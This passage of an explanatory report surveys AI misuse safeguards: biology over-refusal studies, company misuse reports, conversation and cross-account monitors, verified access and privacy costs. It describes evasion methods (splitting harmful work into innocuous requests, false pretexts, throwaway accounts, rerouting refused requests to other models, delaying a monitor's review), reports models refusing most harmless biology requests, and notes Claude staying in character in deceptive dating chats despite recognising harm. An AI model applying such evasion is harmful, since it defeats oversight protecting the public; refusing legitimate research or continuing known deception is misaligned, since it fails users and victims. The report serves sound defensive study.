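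None of these experiments paired a specific harmful question with a more general version of the same question. Karne kept the level of detail constant, as did Uppaal and colleagues, and open-ended questions aren't necessarily broader than factual ones. People who make a web search more general often lose some of the pages they wanted, and a chatbot's answer would presumably lose something too, but these studies don't show how much.

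### The cost to experts

A limit on detail also affects people who need the detail for good reasons. An overview of how thieves work may be enough for a car owner, but it isn't enough for a locksmith designing a better lock. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) gives a mathematical version of this objection, in which limiting what answers can reveal to a harmful user also limits how useful they can be to an honest one.

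A scientist is better off with a safe completion than with a refusal, as the higher helpfulness scores in OpenAI's biology test suggest, but worse off than with a full answer. A language model assigned those scores, so they don't show whether a working biologist would have found the answers detailed enough.

In biology, however, many models still refuse outright. When Weidener and colleagues sent requests about ordinary human proteins with no known link to weapons or disease agents, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of them and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%. GPT-5.5 comes from the company that introduced safe completions, yet it gave partial answers to only 6.8% of the riskier requests and refused most of the rest. The researchers tested the models as customers receive them, so some refusals may come from separate filters rather than the models' training.

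More cautious models weren't always better at recognising risk. Claude Opus 4.5 had already refused all the riskier requests, so Opus 4.7 could not be safer on this test, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 32.9% to 76.6% between the two models. Thirteen of the 19 models refused 6% or fewer of the harmless requests, but three of those 13 also answered almost every request in a separate set of openly harmful ones.

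*Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Watson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with AI agents. The study gave 16 combinations of model and software 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. The agents refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, which describes the same project, reports that models asked to carry out the tasks refused legitimate research more often than the hidden threats.

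These figures measure refusals, and a well-designed limit on detail should impose a smaller burden. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that the vast majority of biology use is legitimate and that developers should restrict only a narrow slice of hazardous information. But some experts work within that slice. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that when Anthropic relaxed the model's biology filter in August 2026, it continued to block dual-use work in virology and toxicology.

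*When AI safety blocks vaccine research* is a first-hand account of running into such restrictions with a question about vaccine design. It considers whether a model could infer that a user means well. But a malicious user can describe a vaccine project just as convincingly, so experts who need restricted detail will probably have to prove who they are.

Until they can, some will turn to models with fewer limits. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how to prepare patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open models answered. A molecular biologist graded the answers, and one of the two best came from a DeepSeek model and cost five cents. This was a single harmless question, but anyone whose request is refused or trimmed can try other models, including people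 who intend harm.

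## Reported misuse and monitoring across many requests

Researchers wrote or selected most of the harmful requests in the experiments described so far. Anthropic and OpenAI publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models, which give some idea of how filters perform against real users. In many of the reported cases, users hid the purpose of their work or asked for parts of it that looked harmless on their own.

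### What the companies have reported

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators hid their purpose by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation and by claiming to test defences for security companies.

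Anthropic doesn't report how many of the group's requests Claude refused. It detected the operation because the activity went on for so long, and by then the attacks were under way. Over the next ten days it traced and banned the group's accounts and notified the authorities and some of the affected organisations. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began work on earlier detection.

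OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer. ChatGPT refused the developer's openly malicious requests but supplied pieces of code with legitimate uses, which the developer probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI says such requests fall into a "gray zone" because an innocent programmer might make them too. The developer had worked on the same code across several conversations, which suggested a continuing project. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared its findings with other companies. It found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the developer abilities unavailable from public sources, though it could not see what happened outside its service.

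Some requests are harmful only as part of a campaign. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. They produced short comments and political cartoons criticising American technology policy. An ordinary user might also ask for a cartoon about tariffs, but these accounts also edited work reports and helped design systems for monitoring social media, which presumably made the cartoons look more suspicious.

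Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows four in which individual requests often revealed little about the operation's purpose.

| Operation | What the safeguards stopped | What they missed | Anthropic's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian developer of spying tools | Nine in ten openly malicious requests | Some requests for smaller parts of the work | Banned the accounts and shared its findings |
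| Group in Yemen developing guided rockets | Many requests | Other requests for help with guidance software | Banned the accounts and shared its findings |
| Russian buyer evading trade controls | No refusals reported | Price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches | Banned the account and watched for new ones |
| Chinese studio running fake dating profiles | Almost nothing in the exchanges Anthropic sampled | Conversations in which an AI posed as a person | Banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies |

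The Iranian case resembles Karne's results, in which filters did much better when a request's aim was explicit. But Anthropic says only that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split up the work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception. In two weeks, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, so better recognition alone would not have prevented those answers.

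Anthropic also describes five biology cases, which were harder to judge because the users were working scientists. It doesn't claim any of them meant harm. In one case, its classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The research was planned for a military institute, so Anthropic investigated and found a service that gave dozens of scientists covert access to AI models. In another, the classifiers blocked a researcher from using the stronger models for work on bird flu. The researcher used weaker models for weeks instead, and Anthropic believes these gave only limited help.

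Claude assisted with most of the work in the other three cases. Two involved toxin research that could lead to new medicines or to weapons. The classifier let this research through by design, because Anthropic had built it mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it, so it never had to establish what they intended.

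All these reports cover only misuse that a company detected. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it banned for cybersecurity misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, all found by its automated safeguards and investigators. The number they missed is unknown, so nobody can use these cases to calculate what share of misuse a filter catches. Long operations are probably overrepresented because they leave more evidence. Someone who asked one vague question and got a useful answer would leave very little. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable ones rather than typical ones.

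### What a provider can see

Besides the current request, a provider has the rest of the conversation, the account's earlier conversations, and clues that several accounts are working together.

An account's history can reveal a purpose that individual requests leave out. Anthropic describes the Russian buyer's requests as "individually mundane", but the buyer also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. An AI provider's records give it the same advantage that a search engine has over TrackMeNot users, whose past searches help it identify their real ones.

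Timing, registration details or outside evidence can link accounts. OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a group of Korean-language accounts that were active during the same short periods, each apparently working on a different technical task. In another case, someone had reportedly used the email address registered to a ChatGPT account to send fraudulent messages.

But an account doesn't always represent one person. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a reseller used a single account to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. In a cybercrime case, attackers used a stolen access key for about three weeks, so their harmful requests would have appeared under its owner's name. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group developing military drones and found that eight had been doing only ordinary freelance work, so a harmful user can have an account that looks harmless.

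### Monitors that read the whole conversation

The simplest way to monitor a conversation is to check each message and flag the conversation if any message looks harmful. This produces many false alarms in long conversations. If a filter wrongly flags each harmless message with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of n messages is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

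At a false-positive rate of 1% per message, a conversation of 20 harmless messages has an 18% chance of being flagged.

Giving the monitor more context can reduce these mistakes. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a detector that reads only the user's latest message with the same detector reading all the user's messages so far. With the earlier messages, it flagged 22% of harmless conversations instead of 51%, and missed 4.2% of harmful ones instead of 6.3%. Earlier messages can show that a suspicious request is harmless, or that an innocent-looking one is harmful. Even so, a 22% false alarm rate is probably too high for most public services.

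*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The test used 582 harmful tasks that earlier researchers had divided into harmless-looking steps, and 583 harmless sequences for comparison. A language model wrote the agent's side of each conversation and simulated the results of its actions. The monitors read the conversations as they unfolded and gave suspicion scores from 1 to 10.

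Pramod and colleagues also measured whether the monitors flagged harmful conversations at the right time. For each one, they defined a window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the user's overall goal. A flag counted as timely only if it was the monitor's first and fell inside this window. The table shows results for four monitors, each limited to flagging at most 10% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the best threshold for each column separately.

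| What the monitor assessed | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | 78% | 33% |
| The tasks as a whole, with the full conversation | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's latest action, with the full conversation | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes that another model selected from the conversation | 93% | 50% |

The timing figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds using the test conversations. With thresholds set in advance, the figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

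Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early. Pramod and colleagues count these as failures because they interrupt the user before the agent has done anything harmful. That seems too strict for the second monitor in the table, which often flagged the user's message immediately before the agent's first harmful commitment, when a provider might want to intervene. Other early flags were less justified because they concerned preparatory steps that caused no direct harm.

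The monitors also flagged many conversations in which the agent refused. Pramod and colleagues copied the harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the first harmful step. With most of the underlying models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these copies. Blocking such a conversation adds no protection, although a provider investigating an account might want to know about the attempt.

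Pramod and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show how well the monitors would work against someone trying to deceive them. A single language model wrote all the agent's messages, so real conversations may be more varied.

### Linking evidence across accounts

Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if the user spreads the work over several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor for this problem. It works in four steps:

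1. An ordinary monitor reads each new request with its conversation and gives it a suspicion score.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers, e, that represents its meaning. It compares e with the centre, c, of each existing group of similar conversations by calculating e · c, which is higher when the meanings are closer.
3. The conversation joins the closest group, or starts a new one if none is close enough. The group keeps a record of its most suspicious conversations.
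4. If the new request looks suspicious, or the group's highest scores add up to more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Several mildly suspicious requests can therefore trigger a review even if none would do so alone. Comparing each request with a limited number of groups also takes much less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. The language model processed only a small fraction of the traffic, so about 99% of requests had almost no extra delay.

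Brown and colleagues tested the system on simulated cyberattacks mixed with ordinary coding and web tasks. They compared it with a monitor that reads one conversation at a time.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Operations caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linked conversations | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
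| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linked conversations | 66% | 1.5% |

The linked monitor also caught operations about 30% earlier. However, an operation counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of its harmful requests, so some may have made considerable progress before then.

In a test stream with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.5% means refusing about 400 harmless conversations. Harmful conversations are probably rarer in a real service, so mistakes would make up a larger share of refusals there. The monitor's advantage also shrank as Brown and colleagues added harmless traffic.

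Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and groupings. They found ways to delay a review and showed that ambiguous conversations could stay in a group's record long enough to cause false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response. The monitor also turned out to catch ordinary attempts to get around safety training, because people tended to reuse variations of the same attempt across accounts. Brown and colleagues concede that a determined user can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

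*Magnet* (2026) proposes that providers focus less on intent and more on what each user has gotten a model to produce over time. Providers would then not have to guess the purpose of a vague request. But a vaccine researcher may accumulate much the same knowledge as someone designing a weapon, so the provider would still need some way to tell them apart.

### Checking who the user is

A verified-access programme asks users to prove who they are and explain their work before it loosens restrictions for them. The provider can then rely partly on evidence about the user instead of inferring a purpose from each request. Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that verified access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

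OpenAI has such a programme for cybersecurity. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added higher levels of access for people who provide more evidence that they defend computer systems. Individuals and organisations can apply. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the defensive work they want to do. Approval isn't automatic, and OpenAI also considers the risks and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Companies must also accept additional contract terms, which incorporate the statements in their applications.

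There seem to be no published figures on how many applicants OpenAI approves or how often approved users misuse their access. In *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, the Japanese version of its application form for companies, OpenAI says it doesn't expect these checks to prevent all misuse, but expects them to reduce the risk substantially when combined with its other safeguards.

Verification can exclude legitimate users too. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a security researcher describes being turned down after passing the identity check. A similar Anthropic programme had accepted the researcher immediately. This is one person's account, and the researcher suspected a software error, but support staff apparently could not escalate the problem.

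Verifying someone's identity also doesn't establish the purpose of their work. The scientists in Anthropic's biology cases had real research projects, and some might have passed an identity check. Anthropic points out that people may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A verification programme for biology therefore has to assess institutions as well as individuals.

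### New accounts and other models

Banning an account often stops its user only briefly. The operator of the service for scientists regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's bans. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT* describes malware developers who used temporary email addresses to open accounts for single sessions. Such accounts have almost no history to examine, so a provider has to link them by other means.

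When Claude would refuse a request, the service for scientists automatically sent it to a competitor's model instead. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes more generally that people may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each provider then sees only part of the work, and a request that looks like a small step to one company may be one that another has refused.

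No provider can monitor a model that someone runs on their own computers. Anthropic banned a user who had helped build a phone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so the ban didn't affect it. The rocket developers in Yemen had also built simulation software that doesn't depend on Claude.

Monitoring can still limit the help people get. In the bird flu case, Anthropic's safeguards pushed the researcher towards less capable models. Companies can also share information to make up for what each cannot see. After Anthropic published details of an influence operation in 2025, OpenAI connected the operation to people whose accounts it had banned the year before.

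### Privacy and wrongly suspected users

Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a "surveillance mechanism" over users' interactions. A monitor that reads only the current request can discard it afterwards, but one that looks for patterns over weeks needs a record of what people have asked. Anthropic says safe access to advanced biology will require some data retention. Retaining data conflicts with the arrangements AI companies offer to customers who don't want their conversations stored. OpenAI may restrict its most permissive cybersecurity tools for these customers, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*.

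Linking accounts also removes privacy that innocent people may rely on. Someone might use a separate account for questions about herpes so that those questions aren't associated with their work. Methods that expose a criminal's second account could also link this person's accounts.

Investigators may also see information from people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic found that several Chinese AI companies had been sending their customers' conversations to Claude, in some cases while the customers believed another model was answering. The conversations included names, email addresses and confidential company data. Anthropic's investigation uncovered a serious breach of privacy, but it also gave another company access to the data.

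Monitors that read whole conversations can also flag harmless users. In *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026), one detector wrongly flagged 120 of 587 harmless conversations, or 20.4%. The researchers deliberately made these conversations hard to classify, so the rate for ordinary users should be lower, though people who work on sensitive subjects regularly have conversations like these.

Providers can also scrutinize users because of where they work. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions in countries it regards as adversaries and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. If a provider misjudges a user based on months of history, the user can lose their account, and perhaps other accounts the provider has linked to it, whereas a user whose single request is wrongly blocked can try again.
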